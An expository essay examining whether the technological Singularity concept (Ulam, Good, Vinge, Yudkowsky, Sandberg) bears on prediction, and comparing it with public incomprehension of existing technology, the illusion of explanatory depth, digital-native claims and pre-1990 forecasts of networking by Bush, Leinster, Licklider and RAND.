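# Technologies That Outpace Public Understanding, and Whether They Amount to a Singularity

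## What the Singularity claim says about foresight

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothesised point in history at which superhuman intelligence takes over technical progress. Superhuman intelligence means a mind, artificial or enhanced, that far exceeds the best human minds at most intellectual work. Writers on the subject disagree about whether and when the Singularity will come. Many of them also claim that people living before it cannot foresee what happens after it.

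People sometimes talk in a similar way about technologies that already exist. When the Pew Research Center surveyed US adults in 1995, 14% had internet access, 42% had never heard of the internet, and 21% knew little more than that it had something to do with computers. So nearly two thirds of American adults could hardly have said what the internet was, while millions of others were using it. Whether that was a Singularity for them depends partly on who understood and foresaw what, and partly on what the word means, which has varied since it first appeared in this connection in 1958.

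### Where the word came from

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He summarized the conversation without quotation marks, so it is uncertain whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or his own. The passage is about the end of a way of life, which someone might foresee, and not about prediction.

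The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in a 1965 paper, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to the note reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He was wrong about the date, but the mechanism does not depend on the date or on his remark about imagination, which is an aside.

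Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the aside his main point. According to a recollection in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he first used the term on a scientific panel in 1982. He first used it in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote there that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a turning point that we can no more see into than the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. This mattered to him as a writer, because an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

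Vinge made the longer statement ten years later, at a NASA symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. *The Singularity and Schools* (Danaylov, 2012) reported an interview in which he still held to the 1993 position. The 1993 essay also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he thought there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

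### What the physics and the mathematics contribute

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved, as 1/x does at zero. An essential singularity, the kind in Ulam's sentence, is worse: however close one goes to it, the function still comes arbitrarily near to every possible value, so its behaviour close by settles on nothing. One page later Ulam describes how von Neumann forecast political events, by letting his enormous knowledge of history induce "a sort of analytic continuation". That is the mathematician's method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known, and the method cannot carry a function through a singularity. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, but they fit together well. (The forecasts, he adds, were mostly right about the Second World War and wrong about the new calamity that von Neumann expected almost immediately after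 it.)

The equations of general relativity give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, which physicists generally take as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. An event horizon surrounds the centre, and nothing inside this boundary can escape, including light. *The technological singularity definition* (2016) compares the arrival of superintelligence to the event horizon because an observer outside cannot see what lies beyond it.

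Vinge's sentence in *Omni* uses the centre of a black hole as its image, but the horizon is what blocks the view. The known theory fails for everybody at the centre, whereas it still works at the horizon, and a traveller who falls through can see things that an outside observer never will. Science 2.0 draws a similar distinction between "infinite" and "horizon" singularities, and notes that the infinities at a horizon come from an unsuitable choice of coordinates. The image alone therefore leaves open whether a Singularity would limit everyone's knowledge or only that of people in a certain place.

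Replying to commentators in 1998, Vinge gave an explanation more modest than the image. He said that he had in mind "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not think that anything would become infinite, and he agreed that the name's greatest weakness was suggesting this. Vinge (2005) repeated the point to an audience of programmers in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*.

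There are growth models in which something does become infinite, and they help to show what the failure of a model amounts to. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the equation

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = gX^{\varphi}$$

where X is the stock of knowledge, g a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. With φ = 1 growth is exponential: the same percentage every year, and never infinite at any finite date. With φ above 1 the percentage itself keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite time. Take φ = 2, a starting stock of 1 and a starting growth rate of 2% a year. After 25 years the stock has doubled and is growing at 4% a year. After 49 years it stands at 50 and is growing at 100% a year, and at year 50 the formula gives infinity. Steady exponential growth at 2% would have brought it to about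 2.7.

Sandberg takes a result like infinite knowledge in year 50 as a sign that some factor missing from the model will take over before then, bringing a change of regime. The equation gives a quite precise date for its own breakdown but no information about what follows. Its failure at year 50 does not show that a better model would fail there too. To conclude that nobody can foresee what comes next, one has to argue that no better model is within human reach, which Vinge tries to show with his argument about superhuman minds.

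### Which Singularity claims concern prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted the discussion into three schools, giving each a core claim and a strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress builds on itself and so speeds up, while people intuitively expect the future to bring about as much change as the past did. In its strong form, the school says that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which let us predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The event horizon school, which is Vinge's, holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and so make the future different in kind. Its strong form says that only someone as smart as a superhuman mind could know what it would do, so the future after its creation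 is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion school, which descends from Good and includes Yudkowsky himself, holds that because intelligence produces technology, technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong form adds that this loop produces very fast, runaway growth until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. The word "Singularity" therefore covers both the most confident long-range forecasting in the field and the denial that such forecasting is possible. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 to predict what computers will do. If the strong version of accelerating change is right, this method is sound. If the strong event horizon claim is right, the exercise is hopeless, and if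 the strong intelligence explosion claim is right, the curve will be much too low.

In the 1990s Sandberg sorted the meanings of "singularity" a little differently, into three: the transcension, in which humans turn into something wholly different; the inflexion point; and the wall, or prediction horizon, a date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. Only the wall is a claim about prediction, and Vinge accepted in 1998 that it was part of what he had meant. The inflexion point is nearly its opposite. On an S-shaped curve, where knowledge grows towards a fixed ceiling, growth is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows, so a forecaster who knew the ceiling could predict much of what came afterwards. By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings in the literature, including the prediction horizon, and he complained that many authors combine several, as Vinge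 did in his 1993 essay.

According to the Alignment Forum, people on the discussion site Less Wrong mostly use "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. Someone who uses the word that way may have no view about the limits of foresight. Evidence for rapid self-improvement in machines would not, without further argument, be evidence that the future is unpredictable.

### Understanding and foreseeing

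Even within the one school that is about prediction, the wording varies. In 1983 Vinge expected the world to pass far beyond our *understanding*. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1990s Wired interview with the journalist Kevin Kelly, he said things would be completely *unknowable*. In 1998 he claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less *understandable*" than in the past, and by 2005 the phrase was "less knowable/predictable". These are different claims, since a person may be able to understand something without being able to predict it, or the reverse.

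To understand a technology is to be able to explain how it works, or at least to use it competently. When some people understand an existing technology better than others, there is a comprehension gap between them, as the Pew figures for 1995 show. To foresee a technology is to say something true and informative beforehand about whether it will come, roughly when, or how it will affect people's lives. A forecast failure is a wrong prediction about these things, or the lack of any prediction. The Pew figures provide no evidence about forecast failure, because a respondent's ignorance of the internet in 1995 does not show what anyone in 1975 expected of computer networks.

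In 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a process that people understand but can't predict, using a term that happens to resemble "singularity". A rock loosened by frost sits balanced on a "singular point" of a mountainside. Physicists understand the mechanics of falling rocks very well, but a push too small for any finite being to measure decides which of two valleys the rock ends up in. Maxwell wrote in *Determinism and Free Will* that prediction at such points becomes impossible "except from absolutely perfect data".

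Vinge's own forecast is an example of foresight without understanding, since it did not require him to explain how a superhuman mind would work. In the *Omni* piece, he predicted minds greater than ours but said that nobody could yet know exactly how they would be produced, and that the means were unimportant. Ten years later he based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He guessed that the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers responsible for it, who would have thought they were only adjusting some parameters.

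Predicting something also does not require being certain of it. If it did, almost nothing would be predictable, and it would be trivial to say that the future is unpredictable. A more useful test is whether a forecaster's probabilities are more accurate than a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could apply, such as "the past rate continues". If a town has rain on 30% of days, the baseline is to say "30%" every morning. A better forecaster says 70% on a third of the mornings and 10% on the others, and over the years it rains on 70% of the first group of days and 10% of the second. One way to score them is to count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and take the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The baseline scores 0.21 and the forecaster 0.13, where lower is better, so the forecaster predicts the weather better than the baseline without ever being certain.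 This advantage shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead, and the lead time at which it disappears is the prediction horizon.

Whether an event is predictable also depends on which features of it are being forecast. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, David Wood imagines a nuclear bomb set to explode when a radioactive atom decays. Its effect on a city is predictable even though its timing is not. Similarly, people might be unable to predict what a superhuman intelligence would invent but still be able to predict that the speed of light would limit travel. The claim that the future after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable is therefore hard to assess until somebody specifies which features of that future it covers.

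### Unpredictable for whom, and since when

Suppose that some development did take people by surprise. There are four different things one might mean by calling it unpredictable, in order of strength:

1. It was unpredictable for most people. They could not have said what was coming, but some specialists could, and did.
2. It was unpredictable for all contemporaries, experts included. Nobody alive at the time forecast it better than the baseline.
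3. It was unpredictable for any human. No person could have done so with the evidence then obtainable, however well trained and whatever method they used.
4. It was unpredictable for any reasoner, a superhuman one included.

A survey can show that most people did not foresee a development, but showing that no contemporary did takes a thorough search of what the experts wrote, since one good forecast in an obscure report would refute the claim. No number of failed forecasts can prove that any human would have failed, because everyone may have overlooked the same evidence or used the same bad method. Proving that requires an argument about the limits of human forecasters in general. Maxwell's rock is an example of the kind of argument that might work, though it applies to more than humans, since a superhuman mind with slightly imperfect measurements would also fail to predict the outcome.

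Unpredictability is subjective if better information, training or method would have removed it at the time, and structural if no human forecaster could have removed it with the evidence then obtainable. When specialists are informed about a technology and most people are not, the public's ignorance is clearly subjective. When every expert also failed to predict what happened, the unpredictability could be either kind, and these are the difficult cases in the history of technology. Vinge's strong claim is that no human can predict the world after the Singularity. The claim applies only to humans, since on this argument a mind as smart as the superhuman one might know quite well what the superhuman mind would do.

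Even structural unpredictability would not be enough for a Singularity. The claim also needs an onset, a datable change from a period that people can forecast to one that they cannot. If the distant future of technology has always been beyond human forecasting, there is no point at which foresight ends. The onset can take time. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) refers to "an event or phase", and Vinge's 2005 talk allows for a transition lasting anything from a few hours to some years. But people's ability to forecast a given number of years ahead has to change. If forecasters in 1900, 1950 and 2000 could each see about twenty years ahead, the limit has moved forward with them and there has been no onset. If a Singularity were fixed at 2030, the limit would be thirty years away in 2000 and ten years away in 2020, so fifteen-year forecasts would do tolerably well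 in 2000 and fail in 2020.

Some authors drop these requirements and define a Singularity relative to an observer. Marc Stiegler's 1989 story in *Analog*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, describes Singularity as a time of such rapid change that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". Transpolitica notes that Singularity University, a teaching organisation, stretches the term to cover the disruption that follows when something like digital photography overtakes film. By a definition like Stiegler's, an American left behind by the internet in 1995 may well have been living through a Singularity, and some people say that one has already happened. Vinge conceded in 1998 that the word can reasonably have several uses and said that his was a narrow one. His 1993 essay calls the internet's power "vastly underestimated" and lists it among the tools that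 might lead to a Singularity. By his definition, the internet was not itself a Singularity because it had not produced a superhuman mind.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what the word "Singularity" means. Someone who calls the early internet a Singularity for her grandfather and a follower of Vinge who denies it can agree that the grandfather could not follow what was happening and that other people at the time could. They might still disagree about whether anyone had foreseen the internet, and whether the people who failed to foresee it could have done better.

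## Generation gaps in understanding technology

People lived with machines they could not explain long before the internet. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber gave the example of a tram passenger who, unless he is a physicist, has no idea what sets the car in motion. The passenger does not need to know, because he can count on how the tram will behave and plan accordingly. Weber thought that people in pre-industrial societies knew far more about their tools than his listeners knew about theirs, but that his listeners had "the knowledge or belief that if one but wished one could learn it".

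Physicists can explain how the tram works and the passenger cannot. He could close this comprehension gap with a textbook and some free evenings, so it is not a limit. Even without that knowledge, he can predict what the tram will do, and does so every time he waits at a stop. Weber's "or belief" needs a closer look because people who believe that they could explain a machine, or that they already can, may be wrong.

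### How well people know their own devices

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as an ability. People can show that they understand something by making it do what they want, predicting how it will behave, or explaining it. They often have one of these abilities without the others. Ylikoski notes that most people who use a personal computer know nothing about its internal workings, yet all of them understand something about it. The predictions he has in mind are usually modest, such as expecting a saved file to be there tomorrow. Forecasting how computers will affect the newspaper business is a different skill that a competent user may lack.

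In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on whether people know how much they can explain. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a 1-to-7 scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including the zip and the can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

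The ratings fell after people tried to explain, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49) in two of the experiments. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining was lower than roughly 69% of the ratings before. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or film plots, so general overconfidence does not account for it.

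A bicycle is an old, simple device with its working parts in plain view, yet many adults who learned to ride one as children cannot correctly add the chain to a sketch of one. A common mistake is to run the chain around both wheels, which would prevent steering. Keen cyclists do much better, so the drawing task itself is not too hard.

Some of the drop in the ratings may come from the procedure. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, discusses regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people rate again. But this alone would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, leaving the average about the same. An experiment by Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, revealed a more serious problem. They had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, try to explain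 one, and then rate all six again. The ratings fell for all six devices, including the five that people had not explained. Wilson points out that in later experiments with a control group, ratings fell even among people who had only copied out a text, though by less. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how little someone knows about zips in particular. The bicycle drawings are better evidence of shallow knowledge because they do not depend on how people rate themselves.

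People make this mistake partly because they confuse operating a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and would be annoyed by an answer about short-range radio. People also count others' knowledge as their own. In experiments that Wilson reports, people claimed to understand a made-up phenomenon better when they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to AI, arguing that the easier it becomes to get an answer from a machine, the more people will feel that they already had it.

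A generation gap in understanding technology is hard to measure by asking people whether they understand it. Suppose a granddaughter says that she understands the internet and her grandfather says that he does not. They differ in what they can do with it, but if both had to write down how a message gets from one computer to another, she might not write much more than he would.

### Opaque to one person, or to everyone

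Weber's passenger could have learned how the tram worked. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) drew a distinction in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that can be used to describe a technology that people could never learn to understand. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that matter to knowledge, such as the steps that justify its result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all. Both kinds of opacity are relative to a knower, so a process could be essentially opaque to humans and transparent to something else.

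The tram is opaque to the passenger only in the weaker sense. San Pedro explains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that this kind of opacity depends on what a person knows, and can disappear as she learns more. Essential opacity depends on her capacities, which San Pedro assumes are fixed. He also argues that the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another. This fits the differences between generations well. A grandfather who has never used a keyboard, a granddaughter who has a website and an engineer who designs routers are at different points on one scale, and people can move along it. Vinge draws a similar contrast when he says that one could explain the modern world to Mark Twain but not to a goldfish.

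Humphreys considers the running of a computer simulation essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He distinguishes this from the division of labour in large research projects, where no one person knows every step but the group together does.

Computer calculations whose individual steps nobody can follow may be the closest thing in ordinary technology to a limit on understanding. Humphreys places the turning point in the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran such calculations on electronic computers. Yet these calculations can improve people's foresight rather than end it. Meteorologists who use such simulations forecast the weather better than their predecessors did by hand, and they can check their forecasts against the actual weather without following the arithmetic.

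Essential opacity may also not be permanent, despite its name. Humphreys says that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. People would still be unable to follow the billions of steps in a simulation, but they would no longer need to.

Schliesser (2026) applies the idea to AI in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*. He describes opacity as an inability to survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time for the person responsible for a decision. He leaves open whether it results from physical reality or only from a judgement that looking would cost too much. If cost is the obstacle, the position resembles the tram passenger's, though the study required would be far more expensive. No budget would be enough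 if the obstacle is physical reality. Neither case implies that nobody can predict what AI systems will do to the world, or when better ones will arrive.

### Toffler, Mead and Prensky

None of this is specific to age. There is a separate literature on the claim that technology divides generations, and three works have been particularly influential in it.

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) described the stress and disorientation that people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. He wrote that people spent about 650 of these in caves, and that most of the goods in daily use appeared only in the 800th. He was concerned more with adaptation than with comprehension, since a person might understand each new thing and still be exhausted by the number of them. He also thought that people could be helped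 to cope, partly by schools that taught them to think about the future, which assumes that they still can think about it.

In *Culture and Commitment*, published in the same year, the anthropologist Margaret Mead distinguished three kinds of culture by who learns from whom. In postfigurative cultures, children learn mainly from their elders. In cofigurative cultures, people learn from others of their own age, and in prefigurative cultures, adults also learn from their children. Mead believed that prefigurative culture was emerging everywhere. She described adults who had grown up before the Second World War as "immigrants in time", raising children in a world they had not known as children. Her account also includes a way to close this gap between age groups, since in a prefigurative culture the elders can learn from the young.

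Marc Prensky, an American writer on education and a designer of learning games, applied the immigrant image to computers in his 2001 article *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*. He called students who had grown up with computers, video games and the internet "native speakers" of a digital language. Their teachers, he said, had learned it late and kept an accent, which showed when they printed out their emails. He claimed that the two groups processed information in fundamentally different ways. He also wrote that the arrival and rapid spread of digital technology at the end of the twentieth century might be called a "singularity", because it had changed things so much that there was "absolutely no going back".

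By that definition a singularity is an irreversible change. Many irreversible changes, such as the building of a dam, are easy to foresee. Prensky's article is about how to teach, and he did not argue that nobody had foreseen digital technology.

Prensky's claim about digital natives did not hold up well when researchers tested it. Sue Bennett, Karl Maton and Lisa Kervin reviewed the evidence in *The "digital natives" debate* (2008) and found that young people's skills and habits varied widely, perhaps as much within the generation as between generations. They compared the alarm over digital natives to a moral panic. One survey they drew on, by Robert Kvavik and colleagues, covered 4,374 students at 13 American institutions in 2004. Nearly all used word processors and email, but only about 21% made their own content for the web. Ellen Helsper and Rebecca Eynon's *Digital natives* (2010),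 which used British survey data, found that age mattered, but that experience, education and the range of things people did online mattered at least as much. It also found that older people could acquire the habits Prensky had attributed to the young.

Skill tests show the same pattern as the surveys. In 2018 the International Computer and Information Literacy Study gave computer tasks to eighth-grade students in about a dozen countries. The students were about 14 and had been born well after the web was invented, but only 2% reached the top level, which requires judging the reliability of information found online.

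Any theory that ties understanding of technology to youth is hard to reconcile with the people who built the internet. Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf, who designed its basic protocols in the 1970s, were born in 1938 and 1943, which makes them "digital immigrants" in Prensky's scheme.

### Access, use and explanation by age

Age gaps in technology use are real and were once very large. The Pew Research Center has surveyed US adults about the internet for decades, and in early 2025 it asked whether they had ever used the chatbot ChatGPT.

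| Age group | Used the internet, 2000 | Used the internet, 2021 | Had ever used ChatGPT, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70% | 99% | 58% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 98% | 41% |
| 50–64 | 46% | 96% | 25% |
| 65 and over | 14% | 75% | 10% |

The gap in internet use between the youngest and oldest groups narrowed from 56 percentage points in 2000 to 24 points in 2021. The gap in ChatGPT use was 48 points a little over two years after its release. The AI figures cover only one chatbot at an early date, and they quickly go out of date.

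Such a gap can narrow because older people take up the technology or because people who already use it grow old. Both probably happened here. Anyone over 65 in 2021 was at least 44 in 2000, when about half of Americans in their fifties and early sixties were still offline. Three quarters of over-65s were online by 2021, so many of them very likely started in between. These people had a comprehension gap in 2000, at least as far as use is concerned, and later closed it. Twenty years of cheaper computers and help from relatives would not have overcome a limit on what human beings can understand.

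The table measures use, which is different from both access and the ability to explain the technology. Someone without a connection may be able to learn but be offline because broadband is too expensive or no cable reaches her street. Someone with a connection may never use it, and a daily user may be unable to explain even the basics of how the network works. In 2014 Pew gave American internet users a short quiz, and only 23% knew that the internet and the World Wide Web are not the same thing. (The web is a system of linked pages that runs on the internet, as email does.) By then nearly everyone under 30 was online. Growing up with the technology had given people access and practice, but much less ability to explain it.

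AI insiders and the public expect different things of AI, but these figures on adoption by age do not measure that difference because, like the Pew figures for 1995, they contain no forecasts.

### From "many could not follow it" to "it was a Singularity"

Some people conclude that we have already reached a singularity. The opening post of *"Technological Singularity" - aren't we already in it?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, proposed that historians will divide time into before and after the internet, as they do with printing and agriculture. In his 2015 blog post *The internet is the singularity?*, Ian Forrester reasoned that if language was one of the first singularities and the internet is as transformative as language, then the internet is one too. Both arguments rest on the size of the change. Another post in the Straight Dope thread came closer to arguing from incomprehension.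 The poster thought that every generation since the Industrial Revolution has seen changes that would make its everyday life baffling to an earlier one, and he considered this a commonplace.

The argument from incomprehension starts from the fact that in 1995 a great many people could neither use the internet nor say what it was. To conclude that there was a Singularity, in the sense of an end of foresight, the argument must assume that people who cannot understand a technology cannot foresee its effects, and that if these people could not foresee them, nobody else could either. It must also assume that better evidence or methods would not have helped, and that this inability to foresee began at a particular time.

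People who don't understand a technology can probably still foresee some of its effects, unless they have never heard of it. A shopkeeper who did not know what an internet browser was could still notice that more of her customers mentioned one each month, and expect the number to keep rising. Knowing how a technology works often improves such forecasts.

The argument is weakest when it generalizes from many people to everyone. The respondents who could not describe the internet lived in the same country as the engineers who ran it and the companies that were beginning to sell things on it. Similarly, the fact that tram passengers in 1917 could not explain the motor does not show that nobody could foresee the future of trams.

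Even if specialists had also failed to understand the technology, gaps in understanding would be no reason to think that nobody could have understood it better. The adults who came online after 2000 learned what they lacked by ordinary means, so their earlier ignorance was subjective, meaning that it depended on what they had learned so far.

If a Singularity requires only that most people not understand their technology, then there was one in 1917, and the post about the Industrial Revolution implies that the first came much earlier. Zips and can openers would count as small Singularities too, since people cannot explain those either. The word can be defined this broadly, but it would then describe a condition in which most people have lived for as long as there have been specialists, and it would no longer distinguish the internet from earlier technologies.

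The argument is easier to defend without the claim about mechanisms. In this version, the important thing to understand about the internet was how it would change work, politics, friendship and trade, not how it moves data, and the engineer may have understood those changes as little as the grandfather did. People can use a system competently, and a few can explain every component, without anyone understanding its social effects.

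Weber gives the best example for this defence a few lines after the tram. He bets that even if there are economists in the hall, almost every one of them would explain differently why money sometimes buys more and sometimes less. Everybody in the hall can use money. But while a tram passenger who wanted to know how the tram works could find out, someone who wanted to understand money would find several answers and no agreement on which was right. Weber goes on to say that one can in principle master all things by calculation, but his own example is a reason to doubt that this holds for societies as it does for trams.

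Two contributors to the Straight Dope thread had been children in the 1950s and had watched the same change from start to finish, but they disagreed about how much it amounted to. One wrote that human existence had changed very little since then and that the internet was trivial compared with the end of segregation or the decline of the steel mills. The other remembered being almost cut off from his parents at college, with one short call a week, whereas his own children sent their essays home and asked for help. A third contributor observed that people had envisioned the internet and mobile phones, but not that the economy would move online or that phones would be used to track down suspects.

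Experts may not notice that they are in this position. Ylikoski argues that scientists are also prone to the illusion of explanatory depth, and that their situation is harder than that of Keil's participants, who could compare their answers with an expert's. A sociologist studying what the internet did to politics has no correct account to compare with. Gaviria and Corredor report that researchers have also found the illusion when people rate their understanding of public policies, so it is not limited to mechanical objects.

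This defence does show, as the survey figures cannot, that gaps in understanding can include everyone alive, and the social effects of a new technology are a likely place to find them. But it does not establish a Singularity, as Weber's example also shows. Money has puzzled people for centuries, so universal puzzlement about a social system need not begin with a particular invention. And people who disagree about why prices rise can still forecast next year's prices to some extent, for instance by assuming they will rise about as fast as they did this year.

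To argue that universal puzzlement about a technology means its effects can't be foreseen, a defender would have to show that informed people tried to predict the social effects of computer networks and did no better than such a simple rule. The relevant evidence is what people wrote about networks before most of the public had heard of them.

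## Forecasts of global networking before 1990

Engineers, novelists and research institutes described networks something like the internet decades before most people had heard of it. Such forecasts can be right in some respects and wrong in others, so this section divides them into four parts. The function is what people will use the network for, such as banking or writing to friends. The carrier is the equipment that brings it to them. The date is when some stated share of people will have it, and the social effect is how it changes their lives. Someone who predicted in 1970 that most Americans would bank from home through their television sets by 1985 was right about the function but wrong about the carrier and the date.

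### Bush and Leinster

Towards the end of the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush was coordinating the work of some six thousand American scientists and wondered what they should do in peacetime. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) urged them to make the growing store of human knowledge easier to use. He imagined a desk called the memex, in which a person would keep all his books, records and letters on microfilm and find any of them in moments. The owner could also link two items, so that selecting one would bring up the other, and join these links into long trails through a subject.

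Bush extrapolated from machines he knew. *Memory expanded* traces the memex to his work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1938 and 1940 on a "rapid selector" for retrieving business records, which Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register company helped fund. He gave no date for the memex, and nobody built one. It was not a network either, since an owner who wanted to share a trail had to photograph it and hand the copy to a friend. Links between documents became part of everyday life when the web spread in the 1990s. But in The Morning Paper's *As we may think* (2018), a commentary on Bush's essay, a computer scientist observes that we have plenty of documents and links and asks where the trails are.

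According to the Computer History Museum, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story by Will F. Jenkins, who wrote as Murray Leinster, eight months after Bush's essay. In *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946), every home has a "logic", a screen with keys. It connects to a "tank", a building full of facts and recorded broadcasts, which is linked to other tanks across the country. People use their logics to watch programmes, make video calls, look up the weather and share prices, keep their accounts and do the children's homework. Then a faulty logic named Joe switches off the censorship circuits. A man who asks as a joke how to get rid of his wife receives a recipe for poison. A boy of fourteen learns to counterfeit money. A woman trying to call the butcher sees her own charge accounts and her husband's arrests, and finds she can look up her neighbours' secrets too.

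Leinster did not present any of this as a forecast. He gave no date or probability, and the circuit that makes it all work is fictional. The story does show that in 1946 someone without special knowledge of computers could imagine the problems of a public network, including the loss of privacy. Leinster seems to have imagined them by combining television, the telephone and office machines, and asking what ordinary people would do with all three.

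### Licklider's memorandum and the RAND panels

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took charge of computing research at the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in October 1962. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Intergalactic Network*, he put time-sharing first, which lets many people use one computer at once, and left linking computers for later. But in *Topics for Discussion at the Forthcoming Meeting*, Licklider (1963) addressed his colleagues as members of the "Intergalactic Computer Network", a name he later described as deliberately grand.

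The network Licklider had in mind in his memorandum was much smaller than its name suggests, with at least four large computers and six or eight small ones. In his main example, a researcher in Santa Monica has data from a listening experiment but no good program for plotting them. He searches the network, finds a program in Berkeley, and runs it together with his own. Licklider worried about how centres with different programming languages could exchange requests, and compared this to the science-fiction problem of opening communication with unknown intelligent beings. He thought most of the computers might operate together only on rare occasions.

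The encyclopedia article *MIT and the Galactic Network* credits Licklider with predicting that millions of people would use such a network by 2000. He may have done so elsewhere, but the memorandum gives no date and no such number. The users it describes are researchers and, eventually, the military.

A few weeks later, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, began asking experts to date future inventions. Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. RAND had developed this method to collect expert opinion without letting confident or famous participants sway the others. Experts answer questionnaires separately and anonymously. The organizers summarize the answers, send the summary back with some of the reasons people gave, and ask everyone to reconsider. The study had 82 participants, 42 of them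 RAND staff or consultants, in six panels that each received four questionnaires.

The panel on scientific breakthroughs proposed inventions, which the organizers reduced to 49. The panellists estimated how likely each one was to arrive in various periods, and the organizers worked out the year by which each panellist gave it a 50% chance. They reported the median of those years and the quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. For the accepted use of drugs to change personality, the median started at 2050, moved to 2000 and ended at 1983. This shift did not come only from the experts persuading one another, because the organizers had reworded the question in between and some of the panellists had changed.

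The panels forecast dates for several developments that resemble parts of the internet. The report lists its items in order of median date, so the order gives a range for items with no printed year. The median date for a central data store with wide access falls between 1971 and 1983. Those for direct links from shops to banks, libraries that automatically find and copy material, and automated searches of legal information fall between 1974 and 1979. The median date for newspapers printed in the home by remote facsimile falls between 1990 and 2010.

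Some of these dates were good. Lexis, a commercial service for searching legal texts by computer, opened in 1973, and card companies began authorizing purchases electronically that decade. Printing newspapers at home never became common, because people read the news on screens instead. The biggest gap is in communication. The science panel considered communication by telepathy, which it put no earlier than 2600, but none of the 56 entries in the science and automation panels' final lists is about people writing to one another through computers.

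Sackman (1974), who worked at RAND, attacked the Delphi method in *Delphi Assessment*. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and argued that laymen and experts often gave indistinguishable answers, and that the apparent consensus came from group suggestion. He admitted that he had suggested, not proved, that most of the results were unreliable. But he was right that agreement on a date is no evidence of accuracy until someone compares the date with what happened.

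### Licklider and Taylor, and the telephone engineers

In April 1968 Licklider and Robert Taylor, who by then directed ARPA's computing office, published "The Computer as a Communication Device". They opened by predicting that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They had recently attended a project meeting where participants used mice and shared documents on television monitors, and they thought the group had done a week's work in two days. About a thousand people were already using the half-dozen most advanced shared computers, and they proposed connecting such groups of users into a larger community.

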